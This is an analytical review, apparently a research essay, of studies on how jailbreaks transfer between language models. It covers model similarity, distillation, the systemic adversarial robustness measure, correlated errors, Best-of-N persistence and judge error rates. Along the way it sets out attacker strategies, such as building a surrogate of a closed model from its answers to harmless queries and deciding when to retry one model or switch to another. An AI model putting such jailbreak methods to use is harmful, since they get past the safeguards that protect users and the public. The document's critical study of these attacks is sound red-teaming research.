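An input can work on a model the attacker never used only if that model has something in common with the one the attacker did use, perhaps the way they represent text internally. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model.

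A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful it was with the harmful request. Angell and colleagues call the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength on that model, and use the highest score to decide whether it succeeded. Together, the two measures distinguish an input that works nearly every time from one that worked once by chance.

They measured similarity with harmless prompts, so that the models' refusals couldn't affect it. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. They did this for two models and compared the resulting networks of neighbours, $G$ and $G'$:

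$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

This is the number of neighbour links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. A value of 1 means the models group the prompts in exactly the same way.

Angell and colleagues then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They compared a randomly chosen input that broke the second model with a randomly chosen one that failed, and measured the chance that the successful input had been stronger on the first model. Across the 380 pairings, strength predicted success well whenever the two models were highly similar. For less similar pairs, it sometimes predicted well and sometimes badly. This relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

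This is better evidence of which jailbreaks carry over than of how many do. The prediction score would be nearly perfect even if only a handful of inputs broke the second model, as long as they were the strongest ones on the first. Similar models also tend to come from the same family and may share safety training, which could explain the pattern equally well.

To separate these explanations, Angell and colleagues changed the similarity themselves. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safeguards, they mixed in refusals that the student had written before training. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request.

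They did this for three pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen 2.5 (14B) learned from Gemma 2 (27B). On average, these two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours before and about 59 afterwards. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs.

In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. This was true of the fixed set of known jailbreaks and of new GCG suffixes that Angell and colleagues optimised on the students before and after training. An attacker could therefore make a better surrogate for a closed model by collecting that model's answers to ordinary questions, which would look much less suspicious than sending a stream of harmful requests.

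Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training can't be the whole explanation. The experiment supports this better than the correlation does, since the student learned nothing about the teacher's refusals. But they measured transfer by averaging only over jailbreaks that were strong on the student, and that set could change as the student trained. If training made the student harder to break, the jailbreaks still in the set would be the most powerful ones, which might work better on any model. Testing the same jailbreaks on a third model would help show whether the student had become a better stand-in for its teacher in particular.

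### Does an attack ever work better on a new model?

The robustness study *SoK* reports a transfer ratio for each attack, which is the success rate on the new model divided by the rate on the model the attacker started with. The average ratio was above 1 for PAIR, DrAttack and Flip, which rearranges the text of a request. Taken at face value, this means these three attacks worked better on models they were not designed for.

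The prompts came from DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Llama 3 (8B), and the new targets were Gemma 3 (27B), Qwen3 (8B) and Llama 3.2 (3B). *SoK* suggests that a prompt may fail on a well-protected source such as Claude and still succeed on a weaker target. This is plausible, but it also means a few very low success rates on source models can produce very high ratios. DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests against Claude in the study's main tests. If its Claude prompts worked only 10% of the time on another model, the ratio for that pair would still be 4.

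Dividing the average transfer rate by the average source rate avoids this problem. The source averages in the table are calculated from the study's main results for the four models.

| Attack | Average rate on sources (%) | Average rate on new targets (%) | Average of the ratios, as published | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 39.0 | 28.4 | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 43.9 | 22.9 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
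| DrAttack | 26.1 | 11.4 | 2.62 | 0.44 |

On this measure, all three attacks did worse on the new models. The main results and the transfer tests may not have used identical prompts, so the figures in the last column are approximate, but they are all well below 1.

Flip's ratio is also misleading because Flip applies the same fixed change to every request and takes no feedback from the source model, so its prompts aren't tailored to any model. Its ratio compares how well different models resist that change. Only attacks that adapt to the source model, such as PAIR, can show whether something learned on one model is useful against another.

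A method can also work on many models even if no single input does. *SoK* measures how widely a method works by squaring each model's share of the method's total success and adding up the squares. The result is 0.10 if the method works equally well on all ten models in the study, and 1 if it works on only one. ActorBreaker, which steers a conversation over several turns, scored 0.11 and succeeded 61% of the time on average when the researchers ran it afresh against each model. The prompts it developed on one model succeeded only 31% of the time on others. The two tests used different target models, but the gap suggests that an attacker often does better to rerun the method on each model than to reuse its prompts.

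Attacks that people can describe in words, such as translating a request into a language with little training data, should transfer between models more easily than strings of odd tokens. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) include transfer between models among their conditions for an attack worth studying. They argue that defending against attacks that transfer would do more good, and that researchers can study them cheaply on small open models.

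Large public competitions give some idea of how well human-written attacks transfer between models. In one that Zou, Lin and colleagues described in 2025, participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The successful attacks often worked on other models too. Most of them aimed to make an agent break its operator's rules, not to extract harmful information, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

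### Images that break only the models they were made for

Images ought to make joint optimisation easier, because an attacker can adjust every pixel smoothly and doesn't have to deal with tokenisers. In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images against single models that read both images and text, and against groups of them. The images broke the models they were optimised on, including whole groups at once, but had little or no effect on other models. The exceptions were models almost identical to the ones used for optimisation, such as a version saved at a different point in the same training run. Optimising an image against a larger group of models that closely resembled the target also improved transfer to that target.

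An input that breaks a known group of models won't necessarily break an unknown model, and vice versa. This matters most to someone attacking a closed model.

Xiang and colleagues later got results on closed models that look more favourable to the attacker, but they did not test the same requests without the altered images, so we can't tell how much of the success came from transfer.

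## How few inputs does it take to break a whole group?

An attacker who can't find one input that breaks every model may still succeed with two or three. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues looked for the smallest number of inputs needed to break every model in each of several groups of language models. For a group of six, the average was 3.3 inputs per request. After all six had trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude Opus, the average fell to 1.7. They conclude that learning from the same teacher can leave different models with the same weaknesses, but other effects of the training could explain much of the drop.

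### Systemic adversarial robustness

In the invented example below, an attacker has three inputs for the same harmful request and wants to break six models.

| Input | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 5, 6 |

No single input breaks all six models, but A and C together do. The attacker needs two inputs for six models, so the group's systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is 2/6, or 1/3. An attacker who wants to break only four models needs one input, A, which gives a SAR of 1/6.

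In general, write $C(x')$ for the set of models that input $x'$ breaks, $M$ for the size of the group and $\delta$ for the share of models the attacker can afford to leave unbroken. Then

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min_{V}\Big\{\, |V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge (1-\delta)M \Big\},$$

where $V$ is a set of inputs and $|V|$ is the number of inputs in it. The lowest possible value is $1/M$, when a single input is enough. For an attacker who wants every model, SAR is 1 if each needs its own input. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also set it to 1 if no set of inputs reaches the target. A group with six separate weaknesses therefore gets the same score as a group in which one model resists everything.

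A low SAR indicates what they call a vulnerability monoculture, a group of models that look different but fail on the same few inputs. They compare it to a network of computers that all run the same software, so one exploit works on every machine.

SAR depends on whether the same wording works against several models, which is a narrower test than whether they fail on the same requests. Six models could all fail on exactly the same requests and still have a SAR of 1 if each needed its own wording.

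### Searching for the smallest set

Finding the fewest inputs that break every model in a group is a case of set cover, the standard problem of choosing the fewest sets that together cover a whole list. The list is the group of models, and each set is the models that one input breaks. Set cover is NP-hard, so people usually use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the set that covers the most remaining items. An attacker also doesn't know the sets in advance. They have to find each input by running an attack, which may miss the best one.

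Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues begin with a joint attack on the whole group. They keep the input it finds, remove the models it broke, and run the joint attack again on the rest. If a joint attack breaks none of the remaining models, they attack one of them alone and drop it if that fails too. They stop when they have broken enough models or have none left to try.

The greedy search can use more inputs than necessary. Suppose the three inputs had instead broken models {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The search would pick the third input first because it breaks the most models, then add both of the others to cover models 1 and 6. It would use all three inputs, although the first two together break all six models.

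There is a limit to this waste. If the smallest sufficient number of inputs is $k^{*}$ and the search uses $\hat k$, then

$$k^{*} \;\le\; \hat k \;\le\; \Big(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\Big)\, k^{*}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of models the attacker has to break, which is $(1-\delta)M$ rounded up, and $\alpha$ is the quality of the joint attack. At every step, the attack's input breaks at least $\alpha$ times as many of the remaining models as the best possible input would, so an $\alpha$ of 1 means the attack always finds the best input.

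The logarithm arises because each step cuts the number of models left to break by at least a fixed fraction. If the attacker still needs to break $r$ models, the $k^{*}$ best inputs could together break that many more, so at least one of them breaks $r/k^{*}$ or more. The attack's input breaks at least $\alpha$ times that many, which leaves at most $r(1-\alpha/k^{*})$. After $t$ steps, fewer than $\tau e^{-\alpha t/k^{*}}$ models remain to be broken, and this bound falls to 1 when $t$ reaches $(k^{*}/\alpha)\ln\tau$.

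This guarantee is useful for a group of thousands of models but not very useful for six or eight. Even with a perfect attack, the factor is 2.8 for breaking all six models and 3.1 for all eight. If three inputs would be enough for the group of six, the guarantee limits the search to eight inputs, but the search can never use more than six anyway, because it keeps an input only if it breaks at least one new model. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the factor for six models rises to 4.6, and the guaranteed limit is below six only if one input would be enough.

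No one can measure $\alpha$ either, since that would require knowing the best input. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues accept this and treat the formula as a guide to where errors come from.

### How a weak attack flatters a group

If the judge is right, the true SAR can't be higher than the estimate, because the inputs found do break the models. But it can be much lower. In the group with inputs A, B and C, suppose the search misses all three and finds only inputs that break one model each. The estimate would then be six inputs, a SAR of 1, when two would have been enough.

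This also affects comparisons between two groups, or between the same group before and after training. If the attack suits the trained models better, their estimated SAR will fall even if the true value hasn't changed. The joint attack used for the main results minimises an average loss for an agreeable opening. Models trained on the same teacher's answers may start their answers in similar ways, which could make that search easier even if the models have no new weakness.

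### Digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. They built three groups of 20 networks. Networks in the first group differed only in their random starting values. The second group also varied the training data and its processing, and the third varied the architecture as well. An attack succeeded if a small change to the pixels changed a network's answer.

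The most varied group had a much higher SAR than the other two when the changes were smallest, and its SAR stayed higher as the changes got larger. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that models with similar individual robustness can form groups with very different SARs. This matters because a network that resists every attack also raises SAR, whether or not its weaknesses differ from the others'.

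They then had a larger network label 240,000 more digit images and trained the 20 most varied networks on those labels. Breaking 85% of the group then took substantially fewer inputs, while the success rate against individual networks barely changed. The networks here seem to have become more alike in how they fail without becoming easier to break individually.

The effect may come from training all 20 networks on the same images rather than from the teacher. Those images come with correct labels, and a teacher that is 99.5% accurate on MNIST would mostly have repeated those labels. Training another 20 networks on the original labels would show whether the shared images were enough to produce the effect, but the paper reports no such test.

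### Language models

The language model tests used harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and a classifier to judge the answers. The table gives the average number of inputs needed, calculated from the published SAR values.

| Group | Models to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1, then Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
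| | 4 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| | 5 | 2.31 | 2.18 | 1.25 |
| | All 6 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 4 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| | 5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 2.42 | 2.23 |
| | All 8 | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The number of inputs needed to break all six models fell from 3.258 to 3.072 and then to 1.728. For all eight models, it fell from 5.408 to 4.072 and then to 3.824.

The original models already shared many vulnerabilities. It took little more than one input on average to break half of the group of six, and about two to break half of the group of eight. A large share of the inputs was needed for the last few models. Going from five broken models to all six took almost one extra input before the training and about half an input afterwards.

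The two teachers affected the two groups differently. After training on DeepSeek-R1, breaking every model took 6% fewer inputs in the group of six and 25% fewer in the group of eight. Training on Claude Opus then lowered the number by a further 44% in the group of six and 6% in the group of eight. The first 6% reduction, in the group of six, is about 19 fewer inputs over 100 requests, and the paper's table gives no margin of error. Training on Claude Opus always came second, so these results can't separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of a second round of training.

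Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report similar trends with other attacks, including joint versions of GCG and AutoDAN, so the result is less likely to depend on one search method.

### Did the shared teacher cause the drop?

A drop in SAR can mean that models share more weaknesses or that each has become easier to break. The scoring mixes the two because a request on which the attack never reached its target counts as a SAR of 1. In the group of six, if one model doesn't break, the request is scored as six inputs, however easily the other five broke.

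This could account for the whole change. Suppose that when all six models can be broken, breaking them takes 1.5 inputs on average, both before and after training. The original average of 3.258 then means that at least one model could not be broken on 39% of requests, and the final average of 1.728 means that this happened on 5%. In this example, training does not make successful inputs work on more models.

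Further training often makes models easier to break. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often against Llama 2 and Mistral after fine-tuning on maths problems, film-review sentiment or code. None of that material came from a common teacher or contained harmful examples. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models were less safe than the models they started from, unless their training included safety examples.

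In the closest comparison, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, 2026) trained models on 10,000 harmless examples of DeepSeek's reasoning. The share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 answered rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B version and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B version. The requests were undisguised, so the models hadn't picked up a weakness to particular wording. Their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but it no longer usefully predicted whether the models would refuse.

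Zhu and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen. They looked for safety falling while reasoning held up, but didn't see it in either of their two runs on the 14B version, in Gemma 3 (4B), or in Ministral 3 (3B). Weaker refusals are therefore a plausible explanation for the lower SAR, though perhaps not for every model in the groups.

There is another problem with the six original models, which learned from DeepSeek-R1. The appendix to the SAR paper describes their parents as base models with no safety training. A base model continues text and hasn't learned to answer requests, so it may fail to give a harmful answer only because it is bad at answering. Once it learns from DeepSeek-R1 how to answer, it will look less robust, even though it had no safeguards to lose. The problem is smaller for the eight Opus models, whose parents had already learned to follow instructions or to reason.

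Five of those six base models are versions of Qwen, and the sixth is Llama 3.1. Models with a common origin can share weaknesses. *One Leak Away* developed GCG prompts on several public models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The prompts worked best on versions of the model they were developed on. A common origin may help explain why so few inputs broke half of the original group, but it can't explain the later drop, since the models had the same origins before and after training.

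The best evidence that weaker refusals weren't the only factor comes from a third group, made up of ten small models, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured repeatedly while the models were being trained on DeepSeek-R1. The SAR for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the share of attacks that individual models resisted fell by 5.3% and started falling later. But the two measures have different scales, and a single model that stops resisting can greatly change a request's SAR, so the larger percentage doesn't prove that the models came to share more weaknesses. The results table doesn't give individual rates for the groups of six and eight, so the same comparison can't be made for them.

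Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments support the idea more directly, because jailbreaks for a student model worked better on its teacher after training that was meant to leave the student's refusals intact. The student's internal representations became more like the teacher's early in training and then levelled off, much as SAR fell early for the ten small models. If several students move towards the same teacher, they should also move towards each other. However, Angell and colleagues tested only three student-teacher pairs and did not test several students of one teacher.

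A fairer test would give the same models equal amounts of training in two setups, one where they all have a common teacher and one where each has a different teacher. If SAR fell further with the common teacher while individual success rates stayed level, shared weaknesses would be the likely reason. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

The practical importance of this result depends on how often different companies' models learn from the same source. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says several recent models were made partly by distillation, but the teachers are often in-house, which doesn't give different companies' models a common teacher. For example, DeepSeek-V4 learns from DeepSeek's own specialist models, and GLM-5 learns from earlier versions of itself.

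### Which models, and which teacher?

The paper's descriptions of its own experiments don't agree with each other:

| | Main text and results | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude teacher | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 |
| Groups of language models | Three | Two |
| Training of the larger groups | Both on DeepSeek-R1, then Opus | Six models on DeepSeek-R1, eight on Opus |
| Requests for the main attack | 100 from HarmBench | 25 from AdvBench |

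The AutoDAN comparison has a similar problem. Its figure uses 25 requests for the parents and 22 for the models trained on Opus, selected separately, while the settings table lists 15. Some captions also call the scores "singleton-completed", which may mean that each unbroken model counted as one extra input. That would be a smaller penalty than scoring the whole request as 1. A model that got easier to break would still lower the score.

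Most of these may be editing mistakes, but one could change how to interpret the main result. The appendix lists six base models, five Qwen and one Llama, which matches the main text's description of its middle group. The appendix doesn't confirm that these are the same models, but if they are, the sharpest drop in the paper started from models with no safety training.

The paper also refers to community models trained on outputs attributed to Opus 4.5 without saying who made them. They may include models from TeichAI, which has published versions of at least two of the eight parents. TeichAI's *GLM 4.7 Flash x Claude 4.5 Opus (High Reasoning)* describes a small dataset of 2.13 million tokens that cost $52.30 to produce, and Featherless' *Nemotron Cascade 14B Thinking Claude 4.5 Opus High Reasoning Distill* (2025) lists another. If the paper used these models, the low cost shows how easily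 many developers could train on outputs from the same teacher.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The evidence is better that language models share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models on a public leaderboard of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

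Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. So the strongest models may be more alike than one would expect from competing companies.

Other studies find that models' errors also overlap strongly on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a programming study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found highly correlated errors among 15 small models estimating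 quantities, but couldn't show that models from the same family were more alike than others.

None of this measures jailbreaks, which depend on how a model responds to a harmful request. Wrong answers to exam questions reflect what a model knows, and models could easily be alike in one way and different in the other.

Kim and colleagues' measure also doesn't show how often two models fail together, which an attacker needs to know, because it covers only the questions both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet the models rarely all failed at once. At least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

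Even knowing how often each pair of models fails together isn't enough. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for groups of three or more. In both groups in the invented example below, each model breaks on half of the requests and each pair breaks together on a quarter.

| | Models broken in group 1 | Models broken in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | A, B, C | None |
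| Request 2 | A | A, B |
| Request 3 | B | A, C |
| Request 4 | C | B, C |
| Any-model rate | 100% | 75% |
| All-model rate | 25% | 0% |

In real results on a set of maths problems, Chen found that 67 models all failed together 5.2% of the time, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from how often each pair failed together. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that testing models in pairs can underestimate how often a whole group fails together.

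### Variety helps one attacker and hinders another

With two models, the effect of variety is simple. If the attacks succeed at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$\text{either model breaks} + \text{both models break} = p_1 + p_2.$$

The share of requests that break at least one of two models, plus the share that break both, equals the sum of the models' individual break rates, because a request that breaks both counts twice on each side. If the individual rates are fixed, raising one share lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose the rates are 60% and 40%. If the second model breaks only on requests that also break the first, the attacker gets at least one answer on 60% of requests and breaks both models on 40%. If the models never break on the same request, those figures become 100% and 0%.

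When models' failures overlap less, an attacker who needs an answer from any one model does better, and an attacker who needs every model to fail does worse. The failures of Xiang and colleagues' four multimodal models overlapped, which made the any-model rate slightly lower and the all-model rate much higher than if the failures had been independent.

With more than two models, the trade-off is common but not certain. Write $q_j$ for the share of requests that break at least $j$ models. Then

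$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m = q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_M,$$

where $q_1$ is the any-model rate and $q_M$ is the all-model rate. If the terms in between fall, both ends can rise. This is how group 1 in the last table beats group 2 on both measures. At least two models break on only 25% of requests in group 1, compared with 75% in group 2.

The trade-off also assumes that the single-model rates stay the same, so the cause of the drop in SAR matters. If a common teacher only made models fail on the same requests, it would help an attacker trying to disable them all and hinder one looking for a single model that will answer. If the training also weakened each model's refusals, as it did in two of Zhu and colleagues' models, both attackers could gain.

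## What must a coordinated attack achieve to show a greater threat?

A coordinated attack shows a greater threat only if it gets the attacker more than the same effort would without coordination. The result must also be harmful, useful, and obtainable from services as companies run them. Xiang and colleagues meet part of this standard, because training their generators jointly worked better than training them separately for just as long. But neither they nor Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared coordination with repeated attempts at a single model, or tested it on a current commercial service.

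| Test | Joint training of generators (Xiang) | Search for the fewest inputs (Elmecker-Plakolm) |
|---|---|---|
| Does it beat the same effort without coordination? | Yes for equal training time, unknown for repeated attempts | Unknown, since the main results compare groups before and after training |
| Did people check the judge? | Only its choice of the best answer | No check reported |
| Are the answers useful? | Measured toxicity instead | Measured only whether answers were harmful |
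| Are the requests new to the attack? | Yes, but from the same test set | Doesn't arise, since each request gets its own search |
| Are the models current? | No, the targets date from 2023 and 2024 | Partly, with some recent small open models |
| Does it get past deployed safeguards? | Tested on research defences and four older closed models | Not tested |

### Four models means four attempts

GCG jailbroke Mistral on 46.2% of requests and at least one of four language models on 75.0%. But the second figure took four searches per request, one on each model. If an attacker had run all four searches on Mistral, and each had worked independently 46.2% of the time, at least one would have succeeded on

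$$1 - (1 - 0.462)^4 = 91.6\%$$

of requests. The next table repeats this calculation for the harder targets in Xiang and colleagues' AdvBench tests, using their separately trained generators. The last column is calculated and isn't in the paper.

| Models | Safeguard | Best single model (%) | One attempt on each of four models, separate training (%) | The same, joint training (%) | Four independent attempts at the weakest model (%) |
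|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language-model families | SmoothLLM | 38.5 | 61.5 | 76.7 | 85.7 |
| | RobustKV | 34.4 | 56.1 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| Llama family | None added | 39.8 | 50.2 | 73.3 | 86.9 |
| Four multimodal families | VLGuard | 22.0 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| | IMMUNE | 19.2 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 57.4 |
| | ASTRA | 14.3 | 30.7 | 42.0 | 46.1 |

Independent attempts at the weakest model have the highest success rate in every row, even compared with joint training. But independence is a very generous assumption, so this doesn't prove that repeating works better. If an attack gave the same result every time, four attempts at Mistral would break 46.2% of requests, the same as one. GCG chooses some of its changes at random, so a second search can succeed where the first failed. The real figure for four searches is probably between 46.2% and the 91.6% expected under independence, and the group's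 75.0% falls inside that range.

The robustness study *SoK* criticises evaluations that report only a success rate, because an attack can look effective and then fail to reproduce. But an attacker who can try again is better off with an unreliable attack than with one that always fails on the same requests.

### Why repeated attempts gain less than independence predicts

Some requests are harder than others. Write $p_n$ for the chance that one search breaks Mistral on request $n$, and $\bar p$ for the average of these chances. Even if the searches on any one request are independent, four of them give

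$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[1 - (1 - p_n)^4\bigr] \;\le\; 1 - (1 - \bar p)^4 .$$

The two sides are equal only if every request has the same chance of success. Otherwise, many of the extra searches go to requests that were likely to succeed the first time or that will almost never succeed.

Suppose GCG can never break Mistral on 23% of requests, and each search on the rest works 60% of the time. One search per request then succeeds 46.2% of the time, as Xiang and colleagues observed. Four searches per request succeed on 75.0%, the same rate they got by attacking four different models. If the other requests are all equally easy, attacking four models would do better than four searches on Mistral if more than 23% of requests were unbreakable, and worse if fewer were.

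Researchers have studied persistence under the name Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024. The attacker makes random changes to a refused request, such as scrambling or capitalising letters, and sends version after version until one gets an answer. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates two ways of trying again. An attacker can send a new variant of the request, or ask for another reply to the same variant. If $p_{n,a}$ is the chance that variant $a$ of request $n$ gets a harmful reply, then $K$ variants with $R$ replies each succeed at the rate

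$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[1 - \bigl(\overline{(1 - p_{n,a})^{R}}\bigr)^{K}\Bigr],$$

where the bar is an average over all possible variants.

Trying a new variant is at least as useful as getting another reply to an old one. Suppose half of all variants never work and the other half work 40% of the time, so the average is 20%. Trying two new variants succeeds 36% of the time. Trying one variant twice succeeds only 32% of the time, because half the time the chosen variant never works. An extra reply can still be the better choice if it takes less computation than a new variant, since the computer has already processed the prompt.

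Differences in difficulty between requests have a much larger effect over many attempts. Biroli fitted his model to attacks on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. His values for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct imply that a single attempt works about 5% of the time on average. If every request were equally difficult, at least one of four attempts would work for about 19% of requests, and at least one of 100 would work for over 99%. With the spread in difficulty he estimated, those figures fall to about 13% and 63%.

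Earlier papers had reported that the share of requests still unbroken follows a power law, meaning each doubling of attempts breaks the same fraction of them. Biroli disputes this. In one of his tests, a doubling broke only about 7% of the remaining requests at two attempts, but about three-quarters somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A power law fitted to a few attempts would therefore understate what a persistent attacker can do. Biroli's model, fitted to at most 100 variants per request, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 variants to within a factor of about 1.2, so researchers could estimate the effect of persistence without running every attempt.

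These results don't directly measure how often four GCG searches would break Mistral. Biroli's attacks make random changes without using failed attempts to guide later ones, and he says his model doesn't cover searches such as GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR. He also adjusted the strength of the random changes for each AI model so that a typical single attempt worked 1% to 5% of the time, well below GCG's rate on Mistral. But any repeated attack would face the same problem, because the easy requests succeed first and the remaining ones are harder.

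### The comparison that is missing

When GCG failed on Mistral, it broke at least one of the other three models on 53.5% of those requests (the 28.8 points that the other models added, divided by the 53.8% of requests on which GCG failed on Mistral). The obvious test is to run three more searches on Mistral for the same requests. If at least one search succeeds on more than 53.5% of them, the attacker would have done better to stay with Mistral than to switch.

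Xiang and colleagues may already have the data for this. They ran every experiment five times independently and averaged the rates. If each run included a fresh search, they could take four of the Mistral runs and count the requests that succeeded in at least one.

Joint training needs a different comparison, in which the attacker trains all four generators together against Mistral alone, so that each specialises in different requests. The method does not require four different targets, and multiple choice learning began with several predictors working on the same task. If four specialists on one model did as well as one specialist on each of four models, the attacker would benefit from dividing the work between generators but not from having a choice of models.

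The router offers some evidence that choosing which model to attack helps. It picks one model for each request, so the attacker makes only one attempt. With VLGuard on every model, the attack worked 48.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the best separately trained generator attacking its own model. Without added safeguards, the figures were 99.1% and 74.0%. However, the router used jointly trained generators, and Xiang and colleagues don't report how well the best of those does alone. Training the router also required attacks on all four models.

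A sensible attacker would sometimes retry the same model and sometimes switch to another. In the example where 23% of requests are hopeless, each failed search makes it more likely that the request is hopeless. The chance that the next search on Mistral works falls from 46% to 34% after one failure, 21% after two and 11% after three. GCG's overall success rate on Vicuna was 36.5%, so if a failure on Mistral had no bearing on Vicuna, the attacker should switch after the first failure. If hard requests tend to be hard for both models, the chance of success on Vicuna would fall too, and staying with Mistral might be better. A fair test would therefore give each strategy the same number of attempts and include one in which the attacker chooses when to switch.

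A saboteur who wants to break a whole group of models with few inputs must also spend effort finding those inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow their joint version of BEAST up to 60,000 search queries per request. To find out what coordination adds, the researchers could spend the same number of queries on separate attacks, test every resulting input on all the models, and pick the smallest set that breaks the group. If that set were no larger than the one from the joint attack, the joint search would have gained nothing.

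Their main comparison, of the same group of models before and after training on a common teacher, is less affected by this problem because the search settings were meant to be the same for both. But it is evidence about whether models share weaknesses, not about whether coordination makes an attacker more successful.

### How judge errors add up

Four answers also give the judge four chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, it would report a false success on 18.5% of the requests that all four models refused. But if the judge is reacting to the wording of the request, it may make the same mistake on all four answers, and the figure would stay close to 5%.

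Such errors matter most when real successes are rare. With ASTRA protecting the multimodal models, the highest single-model rate on AdvBench was 14.3% and the any-model rate was 30.7%, a little over twice as high. Correcting for a 5% independent error would lower these rates to about 9.8% and 14.9%, making the any-model rate only about 1.5 times the highest single-model rate.

This problem has less effect on the advantage of joint training over separate training, since both methods give the judge four answers per request. The same correction would lower the joint result with ASTRA from 42.0% to 28.8%, still nearly twice the separate result. Joint training could gain an unfair advantage only if its answers were more likely to fool the judge.

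Xiang and colleagues' results also limit how often the judge could have mistaken refusals for successes, at least on some models. It recorded a success for GCG against Llama 2 on only 2.0% of requests, so it can't have miscounted much more than 2% of that model's refusals. It might make more mistakes on models that give vague or rambling answers.

Biroli shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, flagged 4.4% of the answers as harmful. The HarmBench classifier, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, flagged only 0.3% of the same answers. In a blind human audit of 500 answers, Biroli then checked how many of the judges' decisions people agreed with:

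| Judges' decision | Share that people found harmful (%) | Margin of error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian flagged the answer | 14 | 9 to 23 |
| HarmBench classifier flagged it | 79 | 70 to 86 |
| Both flagged it | 88 | Not given |
| Neither flagged it | 3 | 1 to 9 |

The last row may matter as much as the others, because the judges may have missed most of the harmful answers as well as flagging many harmless ones. They passed nearly all the answers. If 3% of the answers they passed were harmful, the harmful answers they missed make up about 2.9% of the total, while Granite's correct flags make up only about 0.6%.

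The 14% figure can't be applied to other experiments, because it depends on how common harmful answers are. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, about 95% of its flags are correct when half of all answers are harmful, but only about 15% are correct when 1% of answers are harmful. Biroli's random changes rarely produced a harmful answer, but Xiang and colleagues' attacks often did when the models had no added safeguards.

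Persistence is at least as vulnerable to judge errors as switching. Biroli sent 10,000 variants of each of 400 requests to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The Granite judge flagged at least one successful answer for all 400 requests, the HarmBench judge did so for 395, and both flagged at least one answer in common for 361. If HarmBench flags 0.3% of answers and 21% of those flags are wrong, it would produce about six false successes per request over 10,000 attempts. An equal-effort comparison should therefore use the same judge to score the same number of answers from each strategy.

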